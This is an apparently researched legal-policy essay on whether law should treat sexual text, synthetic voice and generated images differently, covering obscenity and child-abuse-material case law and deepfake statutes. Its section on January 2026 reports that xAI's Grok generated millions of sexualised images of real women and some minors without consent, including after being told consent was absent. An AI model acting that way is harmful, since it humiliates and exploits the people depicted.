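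In *Luke Records, Inc. v. Navarro* (1992), the 11th Circuit reversed the finding of obscenity. The sheriff's only evidence was the tape, while the group's witnesses, including two music critics and a political scientist, had testified to the album's musical and cultural value. The appeals judges refused to accept that Judge Gonzalez could tell, simply by listening, that the work had no serious artistic value. They were also inclined to think that music without words could never be obscene. They noted that another appeals court had taken a different view in 1965, when it upheld a conviction for mailing two records. Justice Potter Stewart had objected that one of those records consisted almost entirely of percussion.

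The judges did not decide whether music is more offensive because people hear it. They accepted Gonzalez's findings on prurient appeal and offensiveness for the sake of argument and ruled in the album's favor on artistic value alone. That condition of the Miller test applies equally to a novel.

### The rule followed the channel

The judges in these cases asked how the sound reached people. They did not claim that a spoken description harms a willing adult more than a written one, and they had no experiments like those researchers now run with voice chatbots.

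Samaha points out that Congress never gave the commission power over indecency on satellite services or the internet, and that the Supreme Court did not extend its tolerance for such regulation beyond broadcasting. In the Carlin case, Stevens left open the question of an occasional swear word in a two-way radio conversation between a taxi driver and a dispatcher. Voice chatbots therefore remain outside the broadcasting rule, but companies and legislators can still ask whether the two reasons for that rule, intrusion and literacy, apply to a synthetic voice.

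An adult who asks a synthetic voice to perform an explicit scene is much like the callers in *Sable*. Concern about intrusion has little force here because the listener chose to hear the scene. The provider can also check the listener's age before the voice starts, so concern for children supports an age check but not a ban. A company that offers the scene as text but refuses to produce it as audio needs another reason, such as evidence that voices affect willing listeners more strongly, or the risk that users will clone a real person's voice. *Sable* leaves room for stricter laws, because a legislature could gather the evidence that Congress lacked.

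The comparison with sex lines is less exact in a long conversation. A sex line played a recording that the caller had reason to expect, whereas a chatbot composes each reply. Someone who asks for a romantic story has not necessarily agreed to hear an explicit one, so a provider that relies on the user's choice should check before the voice becomes much more explicit than the user requested.

Some devices can speak unprompted. If one began a sexual conversation that way, the intrusion argument would apply even more strongly than it did to radio, because Brennan's answer, that listeners had chosen to switch on the set, would not apply. An indecent phone call is a closer comparison. An explicit picture that appears on a screen unasked is intrusive too, so a rule against unprompted sexual content should also cover images. Sound from a loudspeaker needs particular care because it reaches everyone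 in the room, including people who are not looking at the device.

The youngest children cannot use a text chatbot because they cannot type a request or read the reply, but a four-year-old can talk to a smart speaker and understand much of what it says. This is the best argument in these cases for stricter rules on voice than on text. However, it applies equally to pictures, and it gives no reason to let a thirteen-year-old read explicit text. Restricting a company's voice mode also does little if another feature will read any text aloud.

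Age checks are harder on a shared device. Sable's callers could prove their age for each call with a card or a code, but a family's smart speaker may answer anyone who talks to it, and an adult's proof of age at set-up doesn't show who is speaking a month later. This brings back the problem Powell saw in radio, where a station could not reach willing adults without also reaching children. Unlike a radio station, a provider could solve it by allowing explicit speech only on personal devices or by asking for a passcode at the start of each session.

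## Does the case for stricter image rules survive when no one was photographed?

One argument for stricter rules on sexual photographs than on stories is that only a photograph needs someone to pose, and that person can be harmed. An image generator can now make a convincing picture of two invented adults without any participants, so the argument gives no reason to regulate that picture more strictly than a story. Courts have tested the argument most carefully in cases about child sexual abuse material, where the reasons for a ban are strongest.

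### A law built around the camera

In 1977 New York made it a crime to distribute material showing a sexual performance by a child under 16, even if the material was not obscene. Paul Ferber, who owned an adult bookshop in Manhattan, sold two such films to an undercover police officer. A jury convicted him under this law but acquitted him under a companion law that required proof of obscenity. New York's highest court reversed the conviction on free-speech grounds.

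In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material, whether or not it is obscene. The justices reasoned that using children as sexual subjects damages their health and that selling the films gives people a motive to make more. A film is also a permanent record of the abuse, so its circulation adds to the harm. They thought the value of such performances was slight at best. They found the Miller test for obscenity inadequate because none of its three conditions depends on whether a child was harmed in making the work.

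The ruling did not cover writing. The New York law defined a performance as a play, film, photograph, dance or other visual representation. Justice Byron White wrote that the nature of the harm required such laws to be limited to works that visually depict children's sexual conduct. Descriptions remained protected if they were not obscene and did not reproduce a live performance. This follows from the Court's reasoning, since a person can write about abuse without abusing anyone, and banning the story would not reduce anyone's motive to film a child.

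An audio recording of a real child's abuse records a crime just as a film does, and its circulation could hurt the child in the same way. Yet federal law, like New York's, defines child pornography as a "visual depiction". The statutes thus cover only pictures, although the argument in *Ferber* depends on whether material records real abuse or was invented. In 1982 this mismatch made little practical difference, because few people could produce a realistic picture of something that had never happened.

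The Court's concern for participants also limited the right to privacy at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping three reels of obscene film in his house, and said the state has no business telling people what to read or watch there. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to sexual photographs of real children. It said Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control Osborne's mind.

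### Images made without a child

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, partly because it covered films in which adult actors looked young. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the extension.

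Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, said the government could ban sexual images if they were obscene or if real children had taken part in making them, but the new law required neither. A single explicit scene could expose a film's owner to severe punishment, whatever the value of the whole work. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* lists *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic* among his examples. Kennedy wrote that *Ferber* did not support the government's case because the new law covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

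The government offered four other reasons, and Kennedy rejected each of them:

- **Seducing children.** Abusers could show computer-made images to children. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it might reach a child.
- **Encouraging abuse.** The images might encourage paedophiles to act. Kennedy found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
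- **The market for real images.** A ban on computer-made images would help eliminate the trade in real ones. Kennedy thought this implausible, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if fictional images would serve as well.
- **Proof in court.** Realistic fakes would make it harder to prove that an image showed a real child. Kennedy replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

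Kennedy's reply to the market argument is the easiest to question now. He assumed that convincing fakes would drive out real images, which implies that people who want this material do not care whether a real child suffered. Riana Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, cites some evidence in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) that groups trading abuse material retrained early AI image generators, sometimes on photographs of known victims. In those cases the fakes depended on the real images and did not replace them.

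### Section 1466A and obscene images

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn doubts that this change is meaningful, and by early 2024 no court had ruled on whether the new wording was constitutional. The Act also created a separate offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which covers an obscene "visual depiction of any kind" that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings, cartoons, sculptures, paintings and computer-generated pictures. Prosecutors do not have to show that the minor exists.

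Section 1466A avoids the problem in *Ashcroft* by relying on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect in any medium. Prosecutors have seldom used it. In a December 2023 database search, Pfefferkorn found 7,475 cases citing the main federal child pornography statute and 138 citing section 1466A. She suggests that juries face harder questions in an obscenity case, while the main statute requires little more than proof that the defendant knowingly had the images.

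The section's reasoning applies equally to all media, but the section covers an obscene drawing of an invented child and not an obscene story or audio recording about the same child. Prosecutors who want to charge someone over words have to use older, more general obscenity laws.

### Convictions for words alone

The Fourth Circuit's *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008) was the first major test of both routes. In 2004 staff at a public job centre in Richmond, Virginia, found Whorley printing cartoons that showed children in sexual acts with adults. He had an earlier federal conviction for abuse images. Prosecutors charged him over 20 cartoons, a set of photographs of real children and 20 e-mails describing the sexual abuse of children. The jury convicted him on 74 counts, and he received a 20-year sentence.

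Whorley argued that text alone could not be obscene. The appeals court rejected this, relying on *Kaplan v. California*, the 1973 case about an unillustrated book. It also held that the cartoons did not need to show real children. But the cartoons carried much heavier penalties than the e-mails. Because of his record, each cartoon charge under section 1466A carried between 15 and 40 years in prison, while section 1462, the general obscenity law used for the e-mails, sets a maximum of five years for a first offence.

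The judge at Whorley's trial had chaired the 1986 commission on pornography, which wanted prosecutors to pursue obscene text of this kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obscenity Conviction for Adult-to-Adult E-mail About Sex With Children* notes that prosecutors relied on obscenity alone and apparently did not treat the messages as an attempt to arrange abuse or seduce a child. Whorley's lawyers said another consenting adult had written most of the messages and Whorley had sent only one.

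In his partial dissent in *United States v. Whorley*, Judge Roger Gregory argued that the economic and moral reasons for banning images of real children did not support punishing purely textual fantasies that consenting adults exchanged by e-mail. He also asked whether the state could have convicted Vladimir Nabokov for e-mailing passages of *Lolita*, according to Stanford CIS (2009), a law school centre. The Miller test gives a partial answer, since a court would judge the passages as part of a novel with obvious literary value. The test would give less protection to an unknown writer sending a draft to a friend.

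The concurring judge, James Jones, shared some of Gregory's concerns but voted to uphold the convictions because Whorley's lawyers had never argued that the e-mails were not obscene under the Miller test, only that private messages between adults deserved protection. When the Fourth Circuit refused to rehear *United States v. Whorley* in 2009, Gregory accepted that words can be obscene but still thought the court should have reviewed the e-mail convictions.

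The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. McCoy* (2015) concerned only text. McCoy ran a website from his home in Minnesota with more than 200 stories about the sexual abuse of children, and federal agents in Georgia found some of them on a suspect's computer. He disputed only whether the stories were obscene. An English professor testified that they had serious literary value under a narrow definition. The trial judge disagreed and convicted him, using 18 stories as a representative sample. The appeals judges read all 276 stories in evidence and upheld the conviction.

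The same appeals court had ruled for 2 Live Crew in 1992 because a judge could not tell just by listening to the album that it had no artistic value. In McCoy's case, it held that the trial judge could reject the only expert's testimony and rely on the stories themselves. It cited the 2 Live Crew ruling to show that prosecutors don't need an expert in an obscenity case. The two results are hard to explain except by the judges' own opinions of the works, which supports Gregory's fear that a writer who isn't admired has little protection.

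Such cases are "very rare", according to Techdirt's *Court Finds Fantasy Stories Obscene*, an article about McCoy's trial. Kinsley's *The Myth Revisited* (2026) found that every federal obscenity case she identified since 2015 involved children, and that the obscenity charges duplicated child pornography charges. Federal prosecutors had stopped bringing obscenity cases over online pornography made by and for adults. Obscenity laws still cover explicit adult stories and pictures, but for now, whether an adult work is text or images makes little difference to the risk of a federal charge.

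### The Anderegg case

In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit issued the first federal appeals ruling on keeping AI-made abuse images at home, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-made abuse images to a minor's account. The user had told the minor that he made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. The government says he added components that let the program depict genitals, then produced hundreds of realistic images of young children. It concedes that none of the charged images shows a real child.

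Prosecutors brought four charges under section 1466A, for producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. Anderegg asked the court to dismiss the charges. In 2025 district judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, because *Stanley* protects people who keep obscene material at home. The prosecutors appealed, The Independent reported.

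All three appeals judges agreed with Peterson. They first considered whether *Stanley* covered the case. The government argued that it did not, because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too, and that prosecutors had admitted they would rely only on possession at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. The judges found that the 1969 decision depended on the films being in the home, not on their subject.

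The judges then asked whether the government had a strong enough reason to override that protection, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government argued that abusers could use the images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real material, and that investigators could no longer tell real images from fakes. The judges concluded that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft*. They had misgivings about applying such an old ruling to current technology, but lower courts have to follow it.

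The government's best point was that *Ashcroft* dealt with images that were not obscene. Kennedy's objection to suppressing lawful speech to catch unlawful speech is weaker when selling or sending the speech is itself a crime. The judges' answer depended partly on the evidence. Kennedy had left room for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between computer-made images and abuse, and the judges found that the government had mostly repeated its earlier arguments. A future prosecution with better evidence might end differently.

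The ruling covers only home possession of images that depict no particular child, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, an account by the child-protection group PACT. The other three charges stand. If the production charge also survives appeal, a person will be allowed to keep such an image at home but not to create it. This distinction is odd for AI, because someone who generates an image on a laptop creates it and begins to possess it at the same moment. *Whorley* had already drawn a similar line between keeping obscene material and receiving it.

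Other cases are testing section 1466A. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction under it over a hand-drawn cartoon. Unger (2025), in *Legal fight against AI-generated child pornography is complicated*, reported that 37 states had criminalised AI-made or AI-altered abuse material, and warned that some of these laws might conflict with *Ashcroft* because they cover images made without real children. North Carolina's 2024 law follows section 1466A and makes mere possession a felony. Hyde, in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, advises the state's prosecutors to use the laws on real children instead whenever they can prove that a real child appears.

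### Countries that count words and sound

Canada, Australia and the UK, which have no First Amendment, have each extended their definition of abuse material beyond records of real children, but not equally to words and sound.

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations of real or imagined children. It also covers writing and recordings that advocate sexual offences against children, or whose dominant characteristic is the description of such offences for a sexual purpose. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but exempted written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. The court required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof, a much lower standard than Kennedy would demand a year later. Sharpe was later convicted over photographs and acquitted over his stories.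 In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout over a scene of abuse in a horror novel, and found parts of the law on written material unconstitutional.

The *Sharpe* exception allows an author to write an otherwise illegal story alone at home. It is less clear whether someone who prompts a company's model for a story or picture has created the work alone. The exception applies regardless of the work's form, so this question arises equally for text and image generators.

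Of the three definitions, Australia's comes closest to treating text, images and voice alike. Its federal Criminal Code defines child abuse material as material that "depicts" or "describes" a person who is, appears to be or is implied to be under 18, in ways that reasonable people would find offensive. The material can take any form that can communicate, so the definition covers stories and recordings. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge held that a cartoon character could count as a person for this purpose.

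British law concentrates on pictures that look like photographs. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children, and in 1994 Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that appear to be photographs. Since 2009 a separate offence with a lower maximum sentence has covered certain cartoons and drawings. No equivalent offence covers stories. Prosecutors can use the Obscene Publications Act against writing, as they did over typed conversations in *R v Gavin Smith*, or a 2015 offence of possessing written advice on how to abuse children.

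### Abuse images in the training data

In the American case *Anderegg*, Judge John Lee, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, followed *Ashcroft* but suggested in a concurring opinion an argument that the government had not made. He cited a finding that a major dataset used to train image generators contained hundreds of abuse images. If models learn from images of real abuse, demand for the models' output might increase demand for the real material, and the reasoning of *Osborne* could then apply to images that show no real child.

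Pfefferkorn argues that the government may criminalise a generated image if the model was trained on real abuse images. The argument is strongest when someone deliberately retrains a model on photographs of a child victim, because the new pictures exploit that child again. It is weaker when a few hundred abuse images went unnoticed in an enormous dataset, since the model might produce much the same output without them. Pfefferkorn proposes a narrow law against models trained on real abuse images, which would not cover images from a model with clean training data.

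The concern that a model was trained on abuse images gives little reason to restrict text. A language model that learned from stories was not trained on a record of a child's abuse, although it might have learned from victims' private accounts. A voice model trained on recordings of real abuse would raise the same concern as an image model trained on abuse images, even though American law defines child sexual abuse material as visual. For adults, the concern is explicit photographs taken or posted without consent, which is a stronger reason to check a model's training data than to ban explicit pictures.

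### Fakes that pass for records

In 2002, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that, as technology improved, realistic fakes would soon make the ban on images of real abuse almost impossible to enforce. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the government might then have a compelling reason to restrict some narrow category of lawful speech. Lee quoted both in his concurrence and cited evidence that reports of AI images place a growing burden on the police. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, and offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-made images.

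Pfefferkorn expects this burden to grow because platforms must report abuse material and have little reason to sort fakes from photographs first. She recommends investing in tools that establish where an image came from. These tools might help investigators without a new ban, but they do little if an offender removes the origin data from a file or uses software that never adds it.

The argument from investigation is a better reason than participant harm for treating some synthetic images strictly, because it holds even if nobody was hurt in making them. It does not support the wide scope of section 1466A, since no investigator mistakes a cartoon for a photograph. Britain's category of pseudo-photographs fits the argument more closely. The argument also does not apply to stories, because nobody could confuse one with a recording of a crime. But a realistic synthetic recording of a child in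 distress could send investigators on the same futile search as a fake photograph. A law based on this argument should therefore cover lifelike audio as well as lifelike images, and could leave out drawings and text.

### Links to offending

The remaining argument is that the material leads people to abuse children. The appeals judges in *Anderegg* looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission report found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But the commission had reported in 2012 that most research did not suggest that viewing such images causes people with no other risk factors to commit sexual offences. Another study the judges cited left unclear whether fantasies encourage offending, offenders are reliving past acts, or something such as sex drive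 explains both.

The 43.9 percent figure can't settle the question because it describes people the authorities had already caught and does not show whether the images or the conduct came first. The older research also predates AI images, which users can produce in unlimited numbers and adjust to a particular fantasy. That difference is a reason to study AI images separately, but it does not show that they are more dangerous.

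If sexual material about children encourages abuse, stories and recordings may do so too. The 1986 commissioners thought so, and Canada's law on writing relies on a similar judgement. A legislator who accepts this argument for drawings needs a further reason to exempt stories, such as evidence that pictures have a stronger effect. The same applies to arguments about grooming, since an abuser can send a child a story or a voice message as well as a picture.

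### Should the law allow people to keep them?

People who oppose a ban on possession can point out that someone who makes an invented image alone at home has not harmed a child by making it. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, uses *Ashcroft* to argue that the fight against online exploitation should not come at the expense of other liberties. The 1996 law could have reached award-winning films, and the people who decide what is obscene may dislike an unfamiliar writer or artist. If the state can punish private possession because of what the material might lead someone to do, the same reasoning would apply to diaries and drafts. Prosecutors can also still charge people who make or distribute obscene images, or who send them to children, as the remaining charges against Anderegg show.

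People who support a ban can reply that waiting for distribution means waiting until the image has reached a child. Anderegg allegedly sent his images to a minor, and police found the rest only because of that message. Realistic fakes also hurt real victims if investigators spend time on invented ones. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to abuse material to see who offends, so Kennedy's demand for a direct connection may be impossible to meet. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the *Ashcroft* justices could not have imagined such material at scale and that their reasoning should be reconsidered. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

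The case for a ban is strongest for images and recordings that investigators could take for evidence of a real crime, because these hinder enforcement whether or not their owner goes on to offend. This argument supports banning distribution more than possession, since most files that stay on one person's computer never reach an investigator. Banning possession would still help when police search a computer and cannot tell which of its images show real children. For drawings and stories, the case for a ban depends on a link to offending that the research has not established.

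## Is a fake picture of a real person worse than a fake voice or a written story?

An image generator that can invent people for a sexual picture can also use the face of a real colleague, classmate or politician. Pornographic photography could harm the people who posed for it, but a sexual deepfake harms someone who never posed. AI has made this harm far more common because a user now needs only an ordinary photo of the person and a one-line request.

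This is a good reason to regulate AI-generated sexual content, but not necessarily a reason for stricter rules on pictures, because a cloned voice or an explicit story can also put a real person into a sexual scene without consent. Even so, the new American and British offences cover only pictures, and the episode that drew most attention to the problem in 2026 also involved pictures.

### The Grok images of January 2026

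xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, Elon Musk's social network, where users can ask it to alter pictures. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, users gained a feature that let them edit real photos, including by removing people's clothes. Two days later Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the results for The New York Times with data from an analytics company. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

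To estimate how many of these were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the picture was sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. The reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and judged about 65 percent to be sexualised, which implies about three million across the whole period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 across the period.

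The centre has been in a legal dispute with Musk since he sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, but the newspaper's separate analysis also found millions of sexualised images. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases in the sample, so chance alone could make the true figure about a fifth higher or lower, and judging ages from pictures adds further error. The centre also counted people in swimwear or underwear, so its totals are not counts of nude images.

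These totals also don't show how many of the people were real. Better evidence comes from a much smaller study by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reported by The Guardian. Nearly three-quarters of its roughly 500 posts asked for images of real women or minors, without their consent, with clothing removed or added. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January for the research group AI Forensics and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, 81 percent of whom were women.

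X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ) and announced further restrictions on 14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that several governments began investigations and that Malaysia and other countries blocked Grok, though some lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards.

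Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images created by the standalone Grok service because of a gap in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The Act's duties on illegal content applied to a deepfake that Grok's account posted on X, but not to the same picture if a user made it alone in Grok's app. The UK's data protection regulator began its own inquiry into X and xAI on 3 February.

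Ofcom's case against X remains open, but on 14 October the regulator narrowed it to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. The regulator has made no finding on the deepfakes. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after the user said those people did not consent.

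The European Commission announced an investigation of Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The case was still unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

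Vergnolle asks whether the EU needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the old ones. Slow enforcement is a problem, but the new ban also covers small nudification apps, which the duties on very large platforms don't reach even when fully enforced. Ofcom's trouble with the standalone Grok service shows how easily a tool can fall outside rules for social networks.

The legal pressure on Musk's companies has continued. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put its legal risk from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia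 sued SpaceX in November.

### Laws limited to pictures

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main American statute, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images online without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person that someone made with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The person must appear in the depiction with their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature displayed. The definition therefore excludes audio recordings and written stories.

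For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it does not concern a matter of public interest;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence, but the Act does not prohibit making one and keeping it.

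The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

British law goes further than the American Act but also covers only pictures. According to the College of Policing, it has been an offence since January 2024 to share an intimate photograph or film "of, or appearing to be of" someone without consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added offences, in force since 6 February 2026, of creating such an image of an adult or asking someone to create one. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and "film" means a moving image. The ban on nudification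 tools in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* carries up to three years in prison, with a defence for people who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. The ban does not cover tools that clone voices for the same purpose.

The offence of requesting an image applies even if nobody makes it, so a user in England can commit a crime just by typing a request for a nude picture of a colleague. The same user could ask for a detailed sexual story about the colleague, receive it and send it to the whole office without committing any of these offences.

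South Korean law also covers sound. In the English translation on thanktolaw, a legal information site, Article 14-2 of its sexual crimes law applies to edited or synthesised video or audio of another person's "face, body, or voice" in a form that may cause sexual desire or shame against that person's will. It does not cover written stories. The maximum penalty in that version was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, and the maker had to intend to distribute the material. In September 2024 a parliamentary committee approved prison sentences for knowingly possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024).

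South Korean lawmakers had reason to include sound. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telegram chat rooms used for deepfake sexual exploitation of young women* describes chat rooms with thousands of members who put women's faces on sexual pictures and used AI to make fake audio. It adds that few cases had led to punishment, so the broader wording had not yet helped victims much.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a right similar to copyright that would let people object to realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. Such a right suits people who mainly want the material taken down, since they would not need to prove that it was sexual or intimate, or that its maker meant harm.

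### What a picture adds

People usually treat a photograph as a record of something that happened, so a realistic fake can persuade an employer or a partner that the person took part in the scene. A written story convinces only readers who trust its author. The American definition depends on this difference, because it covers only forgeries that a reasonable person would take for authentic. The British one requires something that looks like a photograph or film. Both therefore exclude explicit paintings and cartoons of real people. These laws distinguish realistic from unrealistic material, but only in pictures.

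However, the harm cannot come only from people believing that a fake picture is real. Grok's account posted its images publicly in response to users' requests, so anyone who read the exchange knew that they were fake. Few people can have believed that the altered picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini was genuine. Women still objected, and Conger and colleagues reported that one wrote "I didn't give you my permission" beneath a sexualised image of herself. The user had displayed her likeness to strangers in a way she had not chosen, which is humiliating even if nobody is deceived.

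British law partly recognises this. A schedule to the Crime and Policing Act, *Offences relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism*, makes it an offence to share a photograph of someone without consent if the photograph has, or appears to have, semen on it. The person in the photograph can be fully clothed, and no viewer comes to believe anything false about them. The offence was not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act.

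If the harm includes humiliation, a labelled deepfake still does some of it, and a company cannot solve the problem by adding a watermark. But humiliation distinguishes pictures from other media less clearly than false belief does, because an explicit story that circulates at someone's school or workplace can humiliate them too. A picture is probably worse in most cases because it appears to show the person's own body, while a reader has to imagine the scene and knows that the writer invented it. Even so, a cruel story that names its subject could easily do more harm than a crude fake that nobody recognises.

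Pictures are also easy to make and quick to see. A user can start from a single snapshot. Three teenagers in Tennessee say in a lawsuit that abusers turned school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them into illegal sexual material. A yearbook has photos of everyone but no recordings of their voices. Someone scrolling past takes in a picture almost immediately, whereas a recording must play and a story takes time to read. The Williams Committee made this point about effort long ago, and it matters more here because each additional viewer harms the person in the picture, whether or not the viewer is offended.

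The Grok figures show how fast fake pictures can multiply, but not whether they spread faster than other media, because the researchers counted only pictures. Much of the speed came from how the product worked. Anyone on X could use the feature at first, and Grok's account posted the results where acquaintances of the person pictured might see them. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. If a public account had written explicit stories about real people on request, those stories might also have spread widely.

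Permanence is a weaker argument for treating pictures separately, because stories and recordings can stay online for just as long. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts. A story may even be easier to find, since a search for the person's name will find the text but may miss a picture with no caption. Pictures have one advantage for victims, because software can find exact copies of a known file. Someone can reword a story in seconds, and a duty to remove identical copies would not cover the new version.

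### What a cloned voice adds

American law treats a fake picture's ability to pass for real as decisive, and a good voice clone can pass for a real recording. Unlike a still picture, a fake recording can also supply words, making a person appear to consent, describe an affair or insult a partner during sex. Friends and relatives may recognise the voice immediately and find the words more damaging than any picture.

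On the other hand, a recording shows no body, and strangers may not know whose voice it is unless someone adds a name. They may not know whose face is in a picture either, but they can match it to other photos or recognize the person in the street. So a voice clone of a private person may do most of its harm among people who already know them. That audience is smaller, but its opinion often matters most to the victim.

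The value of recordings as evidence complicates any law on sexual audio. In 2020 a South Korean legislator proposed up to three years in prison for recording or distributing a person's sexual voice without consent. Opponents replied that audio recordings were the only way for men to refute false accusations of sexual assault, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Secret Recording of Sexual Relations Punishment" vs "Can't Stop Fake MeToo"*. Recordings are not the only way, but a genuine one can be important evidence for either side. This argument does not justify allowing fakes, and convincing clones make genuine recordings less useful, because anyone whose voice appears in one can claim that it is synthetic.

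Another gap concerns fake sexual videos that hide the person's face and identify them only by a cloned voice. The American Act requires the depiction to display a "distinguishing characteristic", and gives a birthmark as an example, so a court would have to decide whether a voice can be displayed. A British court would have to decide whether moving images of an anonymous body appear to be a film of the victim when only the sound suggests it.

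Legislators could close these gaps by extending the existing offences to realistic recordings that present an identifiable person as taking part in sexual activity. "Intimate" would be hard to define, because laws on pictures can list body parts and acts, but a flirtatious recording is not obviously intimate. South Korea's test of sexual desire or shame is broad enough to cover a comedian's rude impression. A narrower definition, combined with the American exception for matters of public concern, would exclude satire and still cover the recordings that do the most harm.

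### Are defamation and harassment law enough for stories?

Victims of written fabrications usually depend on older laws. Defamation law allows people to sue over false statements that damage their reputation, such as a fake confession or invented messages passed off as real. It does little about a story that is plainly fiction. In 1983 Hustler magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a sexual encounter with a member of his own family. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the advertisement, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court threw out that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

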